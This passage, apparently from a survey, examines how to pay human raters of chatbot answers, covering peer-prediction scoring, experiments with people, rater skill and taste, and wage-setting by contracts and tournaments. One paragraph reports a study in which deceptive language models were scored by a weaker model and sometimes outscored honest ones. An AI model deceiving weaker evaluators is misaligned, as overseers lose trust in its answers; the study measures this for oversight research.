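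Both the cheats and the employer used GPT-4 in these trials, which favours the method. When Zhang and colleagues drew the employer's verdicts from a different model, chatbot replies often remained closely related to people's verdicts. An employer therefore has to guess which model its raters use. The models they tested are also far behind current ones, and as chatbots judge more like people, human raters have less to add. A rater who sincerely agrees with the chatbot every time scores zero, just like one who copies it. That is reasonable if the employer is buying new information, but a careful rater is unlikely to think it fair.

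### A game about sweets

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested how people choose among equilibria by having 1,988 people on Mechanical Turk play 861 games based on a Halloween story. In each round, the players visit a house and each secretly receives one sweet, either an M&M or a gummy bear. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets in half of the houses and 70% in the other half. A clown then asks each player which kind they received and pays them based on their own claim and other players' claims.

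In about half of the games, groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each of these players received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round, under one of four payment rules:

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that settled on an uninformative equilibrium | Games that settled on honesty |
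|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Agreeing on either sweet pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| A player can gain by breaking a unanimous claim | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split | None |
| Unanimous claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

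In 411 of the 861 games, one person played alone and received a flat 90 cents a round. Two-thirds of these players reported their sweets truthfully throughout.

The results are evidence that strangers can coordinate. Under the second rule, the payments favoured neither sweet, yet more than a third of the groups settled on gummy bears, which are slightly more common overall. In the exit survey, players said they had done this deliberately. The results under the last two rules show that making blind agreement unattractive isn't enough to produce honesty. Under the third, more than half of the players made claims that were close to random.

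But the experiment has limits as a guide for employers of raters. The players learned which sweet they had without any effort, so the game tested whether they would lie, not whether they would work. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that this favours flat pay, which gives people no reason to make an effort. He also notes that repeated play made coordination easy, and that an employer could hinder it by changing each rater's peers and hiding their reports. The people on flat pay, unlike the others, didn't see anyone else's claims, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the payment rule. None of the four rules subtracted matches on unrelated items, which later schemes do.

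### Experiments in which people had to work

Radanovic and colleagues tested their own scheme on students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university. After each of three quizzes, the students graded one another's answers using the correct solutions, and earned bonus points towards their course grade. One group received a fixed number of points, another earned points for matching a peer, and a third earned points under the researchers' scheme, which gives more points for matches on rarer grades. The groups swapped schemes from quiz to quiz. The researchers counted a grade as wrong if it differed from the teaching assistants' grade.

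On the third quiz, the results were:

| Reward | Students | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | 14 | 11.98% |
| Points for any match | 16 | 10.48% |
| More points for matches on rarer grades | 16 | 6.88% |

This is encouraging, because grading takes effort and the new scheme cut errors by more than 40% compared with fixed points. But that difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.0497), and the first two quizzes showed no significant difference. Radanovic and colleagues then had each student grade ten partial solutions instead of four, which gave the third quiz a better chance of revealing a difference. With about 15 students in each group, one significant result out of three is weak evidence.

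They also describe an earlier experiment by Shih-Wen Huang and Wai-Tat Fu, in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching one randomly chosen peer improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching the known answer. Workers have few tempting shortcuts when counting nouns, so the result may not carry over to judging legal briefs.

In a 2014 experiment reported in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Boi Faltings and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers a counting task with a misleading starting figure that biased their answers in the same direction. A bonus that paid workers less for matching each other on answers the bias made common raised accuracy by up to 80%. The employer had to know the bias in advance, just as Zhang and colleagues' employer has to guess the chatbot.

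The largest of these tests of effort used highly skilled peers. As Lehmann describes it, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2021) gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people recruited on Prolific. One group received no reward for accuracy, another was paid by a proper scoring rule once the outcomes were known, and a third was paid for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting. The third group was significantly more accurate than the first and about as accurate as the second. It also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the second. The result supports comparing raters with peers they believe to be careful, as the layered design does, but it provides little evidence about comparing ordinary raters with one another.

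A 2020 study by Debmalya Mandal and colleagues, also on forecasts, based part of the payment on a version of correlated agreement. Lehmann finds the study unconvincing, partly because the average forecast in every group was worse than a random guess.

### Is it the payment or the promise?

Many other experiments used Prelec's truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Most of them told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining how the scoring worked. Lehmann argues that such experiments test the effect of that statement rather than the effect of the payment rule.

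Frank and colleagues (2017) told participants that MIT researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truthful answers, and that the top third would earn a 50-cent bonus. The participants then reported coin flips and dice rolls, earning more if they reported heads or high numbers. The message reduced exaggeration, but showing people their scores after each report added little. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013), participants received no such message and saw only their scores. They claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on, so the scores alone may have had some effect.

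The same doubt applies to a 2011 experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen, who had inexpert online workers classify a website's content under many incentives. Radanovic and colleagues cite it as evidence that rewards based on consistency work best. But according to *Trick or Treat*, Shaw and colleagues used the truth serum only by describing it to workers. Workers who heard the description were more accurate than those paid by a proper scoring rule, and Lehmann counts this as another success for the statement.

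An employer that uses peer prediction and tells raters that careful work pays best is promising something it can't guarantee, because this is true only if the other raters are careful too. Lehmann warns that people who discover this may stop believing such statements. Raters who work for months have far more chances to find out than participants in a single survey, and they can compare their pay.

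After reviewing more than 25 payment schemes, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend any of them for practical use yet. He blames the schemes' complexity, since people can't respond to a payment as intended if they don't understand how they earn it. Researchers still use such schemes. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), a study of how people judge the fairness of algorithms, offered a $5 truth-serum bonus to the top tenth of its participants to encourage careful answers, but didn't test whether the bonus worked.

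No published experiment appears to have paid raters of AI outputs by comparing the raters with one another. Liu and colleagues paid people to judge chatbot answers, but based the pay on test items. Zhang and colleagues scored real judgements of chatbot answers, but they simulated the cheats, and nobody's pay depended on the scores. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models themselves, and its main theorems cover a single deceptive participant, not several acting together. A useful trial would let raters use chatbots, as many do at work, and would measure their accuracy on hidden test items that did not affect their pay.

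## Do comparison payments survive differences in skill and taste?

Most of the examples so far pair raters who are equally skilled and want the same things from an answer, but employers hire people who differ in both skill and taste.

### An able rater with a weak peer

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, when each answer is equally likely to be the better one, a rater's score rises with their own accuracy at the rate 2q − 1, where q is the peer's accuracy. The rate is 0.6 if the peer is right 80% of the time but 0.2 if the peer is right 60% of the time, so the same rater has only a third of the incentive to work with the weaker peer. The table gives average pay per item at $7 a point, leaving out the constant that prevents fines.

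| | Peer right 60% | Peer right 70% | Peer right 80% | Peer right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater right 70%** | $0.28 | $0.56 | $0.84 | $1.12 |
| **Rater right 80%** | $0.42 | $0.84 | $1.26 | $1.68 |

If 80% accuracy takes 90 cents' worth of effort, as in the earlier examples, working pays only when the peer is right at least 71% of the time. Pay also depends on which peer a rater happens to get. The weaker rater in the table earns $1.12 with an excellent peer, while the better rater earns 42 cents with a poor one. These payments lack "measurement integrity", which *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) defines as reliably ranking raters by the quality of their reports.

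Changing peers frequently makes a rater's score depend less on the luck of the pairing. Over 100 items with a single peer, the better rater scores 18 points on average if the peer is right 80% of the time and 6 points if the peer is right 60% of the time. Chance in the individual matches adds a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the employer draws a new peer for each item, the luck of the pairing nearly disappears, but every rater's incentive still depends on the average ability of the pool.

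This makes weak raters expensive even when their own wages are low. If all the raters can reach 80% accuracy, $5 a point covers the 90 cents that effort costs them on each item. If half of them can reach only 60%, the able half need $7.50 a point to cover that cost. At that price the weaker half gain only 30 cents an item from working, so they will guess if effort costs them 90 cents too. The able raters then need $10 a point, because half of their peers are guessing.

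Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee that no equilibrium pays raters more than careful, honest work still holds when raters differ in ability. With yes-or-no verdicts, differences in skill therefore affect the scheme's cost and fairness more than raters' incentive to be honest.

### Correcting for the peer's accuracy

An employer that knows the peer's accuracy can adjust the rater's pay to correct for it. In *Deep Bayesian Trust*, Goel and Faltings (2018) call it unfair to base a rater's pay on the peer's ability, and propose a scheme in which expected pay depends only on the rater's own accuracy.

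In the two-answer model, raters with efforts e₁ and e₂ match on a share m = 1/2 + 2e₁e₂ of the items they both judge. If the employer knows e₂, it can calculate

e₁ = (m − 1/2) / (2e₂).

A rater who matches an 80% peer on 68% of items has e₁ = 0.18/0.6 = 0.3. A rater who matches a 60% peer on 56% of items also has e₁ = 0.06/0.2 = 0.3. The employer recognises both as 80% accurate and pays them equally.

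The employer measures the first raters' accuracy with test items. Their answers to other items then serve as test items for a second group, whose answers serve for a third, and so on. In one simulation, 30 test items given to five workers were enough to start a chain that grew to 25, 125 and then 625 workers. This resembles de Alfaro's layers, but raters don't have to know their place in the chain. The employer can even learn from a peer who is usually wrong, as long as it knows how often that peer is wrong.

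The correction makes pay fair on average, but pay is less predictable for raters whose peers are less accurate. With 100 shared items, the estimated accuracy of a rater who is right 80% of the time has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points if the peer is also right 80% of the time, and about 25 points if the peer is right 60% of the time. Errors in estimating the peer's own accuracy add to this variation. An employer would do better to compare raters only with its most accurate ones.

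Goel and Faltings prove that, with enough shared items, careful and honest work pays best whatever the other raters do. This guarantee is stronger than an equilibrium, but it requires that raters' mistakes be unrelated, given the right answer. Suppose one rater always picks the longer answer, which is better in 60% of pairs, and the test items correctly show that rater to be 60% accurate. If a second rater does the same, the two always agree, and the formula estimates the second rater's accuracy at 300%. Even if the employer caps the estimate at 100%, the second rater is paid as if every verdict were right.

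In a preliminary trial on Mechanical Turk, workers answering hard yes-or-no questions about language spent more time and were more accurate under this scheme. The trial didn't test whether the scheme still works when workers share a shortcut.

### Paying for what only an expert notices

A skilled rater may know something that most raters miss. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert paid for agreeing with others has a reason to say Florida.

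Kong and Schoenebeck assume that raters with more expertise, or who put in more effort, know what less careful raters believe. For example, someone who has looked at a map can still guess that people who haven't will say Florida. Under their scheme, raters report their own verdict and, optionally, the verdicts that methods requiring less effort or expertise would produce. Raters earn a separate payment for each level of information, based only on what it adds to the levels below it.

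In Kong and Schoenebeck's worked example, ten evaluators judge an essay by its length, its writing or its quality. Good essays are usually well written, and anyone who judges the quality also notices the writing and the length. The researchers use mutual information to measure how much an evaluator's observations reveal about those of a careful peer.

| What the evaluator observes | Information about all the peer's observations | Information about the peer's quality verdict, beyond length and writing |
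|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.693 | 0 |
| Length and writing | 0.919 | 0.0041 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.931 | 0.0115 |

If pay is proportional to the middle column, an evaluator who judges only the writing earns almost 99% of the full amount. If it is proportional to the last column, an evaluator who judges the quality earns 2.8 times as much as one who judges only the writing.

The employer can then choose how much to pay for each kind of information. Two of the ten evaluators can judge the writing with 2 units of effort and the quality with 5. The other eight need 4 units for the writing and 10 for the quality. The lowest rates that get anyone to judge the quality pay about 5 units to those who do and 1.86 to those who judge only the writing. At these rates, the two efficient evaluators judge the quality and earn just enough to cover their effort, while the other eight are better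 off doing nothing. The employer has in effect hired the two best evaluators without having to identify them.

The employer needs at least two evaluators who find the most demanding work worthwhile, because it pays an evaluator for extra information only if that information matches another evaluator's. A single expert among novices would earn nothing for knowing more.

The payments are also sensitive to measurement errors. The employer has to multiply 0.0115 units of information by about 424 to make the effort worthwhile, so an error of 0.001 in measuring that information changes the pay by 0.42 units.

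A simpler version for many items came before Zhang and colleagues' method. It also compares raters within groups of items, but it sorts the items by an easily observed signal, such as length, instead of a chatbot's verdict. In the earlier example, raters who went by length scored 0.5 and careful raters scored 0.18. If the employer separates the pairs in which the first answer is longer from those in which the second is, raters who go by length always give the same verdict within a group and score zero. Careful raters still score 0.173.

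An employer can measure length for itself, but it may not know what other shortcuts its raters take. Another version of Kong and Schoenebeck's scheme is meant to infer the shortcuts from the raters' own reports, though its proof requires an unlimited number of items. Kong and Schoenebeck also suggest giving some raters only 15 seconds per item and paying the others for what they add to those hasty ratings.

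Kong and Schoenebeck's central assumption is plausible for the map question but less so for specialist work. A tax lawyer who spots an error immediately may have no idea what a novice would have concluded. They add that the assumption fails if raters secretly agree to base their answers on something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. They did not test the scheme on people.

Experiments with language models suggest that a weak judge can sometimes rank stronger participants. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* has a small model predict one participant's answer with and without seeing another participant's, and scores the second participant by how much the prediction improves. When a predictor with 7 billion parameters (a measure of model size) compared models with 8, 70 and 405 billion, it generally gave the larger ones higher scores. The method penalised deceptive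 answers more effectively as the gap in size grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the predictor. One possible explanation is that a predictor that can't solve a problem relies more on the answer it sees, so a misleading answer makes its prediction much worse. By contrast, small models that graded answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. But the correlation between the method's scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and only 0.02 in the humanities, and in one test deceptive participants outscored honest ones once they made up half of the group. The results show that comparisons can rank answers, but all the participants were models, so they don't show whether comparisons would get a person to make the effort to read the answers.

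### When raters rightly disagree

Better methods for measuring skill don't help when two careful raters want different things. Suppose 70% of raters prefer concise answers and 30% prefer detailed ones. On a pair where one answer is concise and the other detailed, a rater from the majority matches a random peer 70% of the time and a rater from the minority 30% of the time. Both match on unrelated pairs half of the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme then gives these average scores:

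| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Majority rater, honest | +0.20 |
| Minority rater, honest | −0.20 |
| Minority rater who reports the majority's preference | +0.20 |
| Any rater who flips a coin | 0 |

A rater whose taste is in the minority earns less for an honest verdict than for a coin flip, and earns the most by reporting the majority's taste. At $10 a point, honesty costs this rater $4 an item. Dasgupta and Ghosh designed the scheme for questions with a right answer, and they acknowledge that honest raters may be in the minority when a question has no right answer.

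This also harms the chatbot. If raters report honestly, a reward model scores the concise answer about 0.85 points higher, which corresponds to a 70% chance that a person prefers it. If the minority copy the majority, the verdicts look unanimous, so the fitted lead grows without limit and the company never learns that almost a third of its raters wanted more detail.

### Scoring raters by type

Agarwal and colleagues propose grouping raters who respond to items in similar ways and learning how the groups' reports relate. In their example of students grading essays, some grade accurately, some use only the top and bottom grades, and some give low grades to good essays and high grades to bad ones. An "A" from a student who uses only the extremes may then earn a point when paired with an accurate grader's "B" for the same essay.

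The scheme works as follows:

1. The employer has raters judge some of the same items and estimates which of their verdicts go together more often than chance would produce.
2. It puts two raters in the same group if their verdicts relate to a third rater's in nearly the same way.
3. For each pair of groups, it makes a table of which verdicts go together.
4. It scores each rater against a random peer by correlated agreement, using the table for their two groups.

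Sorting 1,000 raters into ten groups reduces the number of tables the employer needs from 499,500, one for each pair of raters, to 55, including one for each group compared with itself.

When raters have different tastes, the tables can reward disagreement instead of agreement. If raters who prefer concise answers always disagree with those who prefer detailed ones, a rater earns a point for disagreeing with a peer from the other group. If the two groups agree on half of the pairs and disagree on the rest, their verdicts are unrelated overall, and raters earn something only when they meet a peer from their own group. A minority rater no longer gains by pretending to share the majority's taste, but still earns less on average because peers from the same group are rarer. The employer can't fix this by pairing raters who share a taste, because the guarantee requires every rater to regard all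 the others as equally likely peers.

The guarantee is approximate. Let ε₁ be the error from treating the members of a group as identical, and ε₂ the error in estimating how the groups' verdicts relate. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a rater can earn at most ε₁ + ε₂ more than they would if everyone were honest, even if all the raters coordinate. Raters who ignore the items score zero on average, and earn strictly less than honest raters if each honest rater's ideal score is above ε₁ + ε₂. This condition is hard to meet for close calls. When careful raters split 60 to 40, their score is only 0.02, so the combined error must be smaller than that.

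More data reduces ε₂ but not ε₁, which falls only if the groups are smaller or more uniform. To form the groups, the employer needs each rater to judge a number of shared items that grows with n²/γ², where n is the number of possible verdicts and γ is the precision needed to tell the groups apart. A five-point scale therefore requires about six times as many shared items as a yes-or-no question. If the employer assumes that every item has a hidden right answer and every rater has fixed error rates, it can estimate the tables without having all members of a group judge the same items. But the number of reports that guarantees an accurate estimate then grows with n⁷, so it is about 600 times larger for five options than for two.

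Agarwal and colleagues tested the grouping on eight datasets, each labeled by between 10 and 766 workers, on tasks such as rating websites or identifying dogs. With 15% as many groups as workers, the average worker could gain at most 20% of expected pay by misreporting. This is encouraging, but the largest dataset would need about 115 groups and more than 6,000 tables. The 20% figure also leaves out ε₂, which couldn't be measured because the workers had judged too few items in common, and no worker's pay depended on the scores.

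Grouping raters doesn't restore the incentive lost when a rater is paired with a weak peer. An 80% rater still scores 0.06 with a 60% peer, even if the employer knows exactly how their verdicts relate. The scheme also doesn't separate taste from error. Raters can form a group because they share a liking for bullet points or because they share a misconception about shipping insurance. The scheme pays both groups for honest reports, so the employer still has to decide which group to believe.

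### Taste or mistake?

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear instructions, and as signal when the task makes raters draw on their own beliefs and experience. Employers can reduce the noise by correcting mistakes and explaining the task better. Until they do, paying for agreement penalises raters when the employer's unclear instructions cause them to disagree.

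Both kinds are common in ratings of AI outputs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists causes of disagreement, based on 100 disagreements from each of two datasets of chatbot answers. Some concern style, such as how long an answer should be or whether it should use lists, which the study attributes to taste and not content. Raters also disagree about when a chatbot should refuse a request and which of two refusals is better. Raters tend to favour longer answers overall, but individuals often differ.

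Hiring experts doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. The study attributes this to their different clinical frameworks and values. It also cites DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which raters' demographic characteristics predicted much of their disagreement. Mental health care may be unusually contested, and programmers would probably agree more often about whether code runs.

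How much of raters' disagreement comes from taste and how much from error depends on the job, so an employer has to estimate the split for its own items. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic from random disagreement, and an employer can separate the two by having raters judge some items twice. Suppose two raters disagree on 30% of pairs, but each gives the same verdict on 90% of repeated pairs. If slips are equally common on every pair, two raters with identical views would disagree on 10% of them. The 30% rate then implies that these raters hold different views on a quarter of the pairs, which account for three-quarters of their disagreements.

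Repeating items can't reveal a mistake that a rater makes every time, so the employer also needs test items for the parts of the job that have right answers. If a rater of legal briefs reliably catches false citations but disagrees with colleagues about tone, the disagreement is probably about taste, and the employer has no reason to pay that rater less.

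## How is the level of pay set when raters' costs are unknown?

Test items, repeated items and comparisons between raters produce scores. The employer then has to convert those scores into dollars, usually without knowing how much effort the raters needed to earn them.

### From a score to a wage

The simplest conversion is linear:

pay = a × score + b.

The rate a, like a bonus for right answers, must be high enough to make the last bit of effort the employer wants worthwhile for the rater. The fixed part b works like a flat fee and affects only who takes the job.

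*High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) gives an example of how expensive linear pay can be. Full effort costs a rater $10 and scores 10 on average, while 90% of full effort costs $9 and scores 9.9. The last tenth of the effort costs $1 but adds only 0.1 to the score, so *a* must be $10 a point to make full effort worthwhile. With *b* at zero, average pay is $100. Setting *b* at −$90 would cut average pay to $10, but scores are noisy and can fall to zero, so an unlucky rater could owe $90. Under the no-fines condition, the employer pays ten times what the effort costs.

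### Pay that keeps weak raters away

Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues (2013), in *Dwelling on the Negative*, design payments that attract only raters above a chosen level of accuracy. Raters say which of two items is better, earn money for agreeing with a peer, and pay a fine for disagreeing.

Suppose the employer wants only raters who can reach 70% accuracy, those who take the job average 80%, and working on an item costs anyone 90 cents' worth of effort. A reward and a fine of $3.75 each then produce these results:

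| Rater | Chance of agreeing | Average pay | Gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Works, right 60% of the time | 56% | $0.45 | −$0.45 |
| Works, right 70% of the time | 62% | $0.90 | $0.00 |
| Works, right 80% of the time | 68% | $1.35 | $0.45 |

Weak raters lose money by working and gain nothing by guessing, so they don't take part. Witkowski and colleagues prove that expected pay is no higher than under the cheapest scheme for an employer that can already tell who is above the threshold.

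Without fines, the employer in the example has to pay $7.50 for each match to make a 70% rater work instead of guess. An 80% rater then averages $5.10 an item instead of $1.35. Witkowski and colleagues find that ruling out fines multiplies the expected cost by two to five, even if the employer can test who is above the threshold. Without such a test, raters below the threshold no longer stay away, because guessing now pays $3.75 an item.

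Unpaid training hours can sort raters in a similar way, since only people who expect to earn enough later will complete them. But this requirement also excludes able people who can't afford to work unpaid.

### Choosing how many raters to motivate

Frangias, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Contract Design for Crowdsourced Ranking*, consider an employer that wants to rank many items, such as chatbot answers, from raters' pairwise comparisons. Every rater's batch includes a few test items that an expert has already judged. Raters who get all of them right earn a fixed sum p, and the rest earn nothing.

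In the model, a rater who works turns out to be reliable with probability π, and one who doesn't work guesses. Let h be the chance that the test items expose an unreliable rater. Working raises the chance of being paid by πh, so a batch of d comparisons that cost the rater k each is worth the effort if

p ≥ dk / (πh).

Suppose each rater makes 100 comparisons at 90 cents' worth of effort each, π is 80%, and the expert has settled 13 of the comparisons. A guesser gets all 13 right one time in 8,192, so h is almost 1 and p is about $112.50. Average pay is about $90, so raters earn almost no rent. The expert's workload hardly grows with the pool. Thirteen comparisons give a 97.5% chance of exposing every unreliable rater in a pool of 1,000, and 23 give the same chance in a pool of a million. The workload stays small because all the raters get the same test comparisons, but this also makes it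 easy for them to share the answers.

The low cost depends on the assumption that reliable raters never make mistakes. A careful rater who is right 80% of the time would get all 13 comparisons right, and be paid, only about 5% of the time.

An employer that can't observe raters' differing costs can decide how many raters it needs and pay just enough to motivate that many. Suppose the costs of 1,000 raters are spread evenly between zero and $2 a comparison. A payment of $75 motivates the 300 whose cost is below 60 cents, and the total is about $18,000. The other raters guess and almost never get paid. Motivating 600 raters takes a payment of $150, and the total rises to about $72,000. The total quadruples when the number of motivated raters doubles because those who would have worked for $75 also get $150.

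### Finding the price by experiment

To choose that payment, the employer needs to know roughly how raters' costs are distributed. If it doesn't want to hold an auction for the job, it can learn this from how raters respond to different payments.

Liu and Chen (2016), in *Learning to Incentivize*, assume that all raters are equally accurate when they work and equally accurate when they don't, but that the cost of working varies by rater and item. Raters earn a bonus B for matching a peer, on top of a base payment. Each works on an item only if its cost is below a cutoff, which equals

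B × (gain in accuracy from working) × (2 × peers' average accuracy − 1).

Suppose working raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, and costs are spread evenly between zero and $1 an item.

| Bonus per match | Share of items worked on | Average accuracy | Average bonus pay per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 12.5% | 62.5% | $1.33 |
| $5.00 | 33% | 67% | $2.78 |
| $7.50 | 75% | 75% | $4.69 |
| $8.33 | 100% | 80% | $5.67 |

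The first $2.50 of bonus adds two and a half points of accuracy, while the last 83 cents adds five, because raters gain more from taking care when the others do too. Liu and Chen show that comparing a rater with the majority of the others, rather than with one peer, is cheaper if enough raters judge each item.

An employer that doesn't know the costs can learn them as follows:

1. Raters report what an item would cost them.
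2. The employer draws a cutoff at random. Raters who reported a higher cost get the bonus with a probability that doesn't depend on their answer.
3. For each remaining rater, the employer uses the other raters' cost reports to calculate the bonus that matches the cutoff, and adds a little extra.
4. The employer announces the bonuses, and the raters judge the item.

Raters can't raise their own bonus by exaggerating their costs, and if they exaggerate, they risk losing the chance to earn more by working, so reporting costs nearly honestly is approximately an equilibrium. But raters may not know what an item will cost them until they have read it. Liu and Chen also acknowledge that raters could earn more by agreeing on answers without looking at the items.

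Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, need no cost reports, and they use Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, under which blind agreement earns nothing. The employer splits the raters into two groups and tries out a range of bonuses. At each bonus it measures the match rate m, from which it can calculate average accuracy:

1/2 + √(2m − 1) / 2.

A match rate of 68%, for example, implies 80% accuracy. The employer then offers each group the bonus that worked best in the other group. Raters can therefore raise only the other group's pay by idling to make the employer think it must pay more.

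Both papers measure success by **regret**, the employer's total shortfall over T rounds relative to what it would have achieved had it known the best bonus from the start. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) with cost reports and T^(3/4) with posted prices. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks slowly towards zero. With 1,000 times as many rounds, its upper limit falls by a factor of 10 with cost reports and about 6 with posted prices.

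The posted-price scheme also uses many of its rounds to test bonuses. Over 10,000 rounds, it tries ten bonuses about 920 times each, leaving only 8% of the rounds for using the result. Over a million rounds, testing still takes up a little under half.

The formula for accuracy, like Goel and Faltings' correction, fails when raters make the same mistakes. For the raters in the earlier example who copied a chatbot, it gives 90% accuracy instead of the true 70%, so the employer would conclude that a low bonus was enough.

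### A menu for experts

*Contracting for Information* (Wang, 2026) studies an employer that can see which method an expert uses but not how costly the expert finds it. Suppose a lawyer can check up to ten citations in a brief. Each check costs an efficient lawyer $1 worth of effort and a slow one $2. If the employer wants ten checks from everyone, it has to pay each lawyer $20, so the efficient lawyer earns a rent of $10.

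The employer can instead offer a choice between ten checks for $14 and four checks for $8. The efficient lawyer picks ten and the slow one picks four. The efficient lawyer's rent falls to $4, which is what they would gain by choosing the smaller job. Wang proves that, when training is left out, efficient experts do the ideal amount of work under the best menu, and slow ones do no more than the ideal, and often less.

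But rent also gives experts a reason to become efficient. If training raises a lawyer's chance of being efficient by 30 percentage points, it is worth $3 a brief to the lawyer when everyone gets $20, but only $1.20 under the menu. Wang finds that the employer should encourage such hidden investment only if it costs less than a certain amount. With two levels of cost, some worthwhile training never happens because the employer doesn't receive all the benefit, while with more than two, the employer may encourage too much training.

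An employer can use the menu to pay for work that leaves evidence that it was done, such as running a program or looking up a case, but not for careful reading.

### Paying by rank

Linear pay is expensive when a little less effort hardly changes the score. Zhang and Schoenebeck propose paying raters by rank instead, since a small drop in score can lower a rater's rank by many places. The cost of motivating raters then depends on the score's **sensitivity**, which is the rate at which its average rises with effort, divided by its standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, higher sensitivity lets the employer get the same effort for less money.

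A single large prize may not attract anyone. In one of Zhang and Schoenebeck's examples, an $80 prize for the best of ten raters would motivate each to put in $10 worth of effort, but they would refuse to take part because they would earn only $8 on average. Raising the prize would change how hard they work. Zhang and Schoenebeck find that when pay has to cover effort, the best scheme rewards more of the raters.

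For example, take a large pool of raters who each judge 100 items with known answers, and for whom effort e costs $10e². If the employer pays about $104 to everyone except the lowest-scoring 13%, raters do best by working hard enough to reach about 80% accuracy. They earn about $90 on average, which just covers the cost of their effort. At that accuracy, a $6 bonus for each right answer would cost the employer $480 per rater.

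A fixed threshold can save as much as a tournament, but it fails if the items prove harder than expected. In a tournament, harder items lower everyone's score, and the same share of raters still gets paid. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey, whose work Zhang and Schoenebeck describe, showed that tournaments do better than individual contracts when luck that affects all raters, such as the difficulty of the items, varies enough. Individual contracts do better when there is no shared luck.

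The main weakness is the assumption that raters are alike. If a fifth of them find the work too hard and guess, they fill the bottom 13%, and everyone else can collect $104 for much less effort.

Payment by rank can also reward dishonesty. When only the top scorer wins, raters may gain from reports that make their scores more variable but lower on average. Zhang and Schoenebeck propose adding random noise to every score, which makes such reports less attractive but also reduces sensitivity. In their simulations based on real data, payment by rank still cost significantly less than linear pay.

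The tournament in *Spot Check Equivalence* is simpler. It pays raters a fixed sum for each rater they beat, so the employer knows the total bill in advance. With 100 raters there are 4,950 pairs, and at $2 a win the bill is $9,900.

### Scores that stay honest under any bonus

Under most peer-prediction schemes, a rater gets the highest average score by being honest, but that isn't enough if pay depends on a threshold or rank. In the earlier example, where 80% of answers are acceptable, Radanovic and colleagues' scheme gives the highest score on an item to a rater who matches a peer on "flawed". A careful, honest rater gets that score on 16% of items, while one who calls everything flawed gets it on 32%. Honesty still gives the higher average, but a bonus paid only for the highest score on an item would favour the dishonest rater.

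*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* sets a stricter standard. For every possible score, a rater whose peer is honest must be at least as likely to get that score or higher by being honest as by using any other strategy. Honesty is then best under any payment that rises with the score. No existing scheme meets this standard without strong assumptions.

One solution is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, as in Hossain and Okui's lottery rule. But a single lottery for the whole batch hides most of the information about effort. Separate lotteries for small groups of items preserve more of it.

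The paper also introduces **enforced agreement** for yes-or-no verdicts. The employer fixes the number of "acceptable" verdicts in advance, say 50 out of 100, and randomly flips any excess before counting matches. A rater who calls everything acceptable then does no better than one who guesses.

The next table compares a careful rater with a guesser over 100 evenly split items. Each has a careful peer who is right 80% of the time. A larger gap between the careful rater and the guesser makes it easier to pay for effort instead of luck.

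| Scoring method | Gap in average score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Counting matches | 3.9 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's simplest version | 2.6 |
| The same, with 50 lotteries of two items | 1.3 |
| The same, with ten lotteries of ten items | 0.6 |
| The same, with one lottery | 0.2 |

Enforced agreement is designed to keep most of the precision of counting matches. In most of the settings with two possible verdicts that the paper simulated, it was the most sensitive of the schemes that meet the standard. It should therefore be the cheapest of them to use when paying by rank, if scores follow a bell curve. With three or more possible verdicts, it no longer meets the standard, and Radanovic and colleagues' scheme with separate lotteries was the most sensitive.

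### A tournament for expert reviewers

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, used a tournament to pay graduate students and industry experts who reviewed questions for a test of AI models. Two reviewers assessed each question independently. Both received a base wage, and the one whose review scored higher also earned a bonus if that score cleared a minimum. The minimum discourages the two reviewers from each doing poor work and sharing the bonuses over time.

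Jin and colleagues prove that careful work leaves a reviewer better off if the bonus exceeds the cost of the extra effort divided by the smallest increase it brings in the chance of winning the bonus. If the extra effort costs the reviewer the equivalent of $20 and raises that chance by at least 25 percentage points, the bonus must exceed $80. They estimated the cost and the increase for each discipline in a pilot. They also audited 5 to 10% of approved questions and penalised both reviewers when the audit revealed a flaw.

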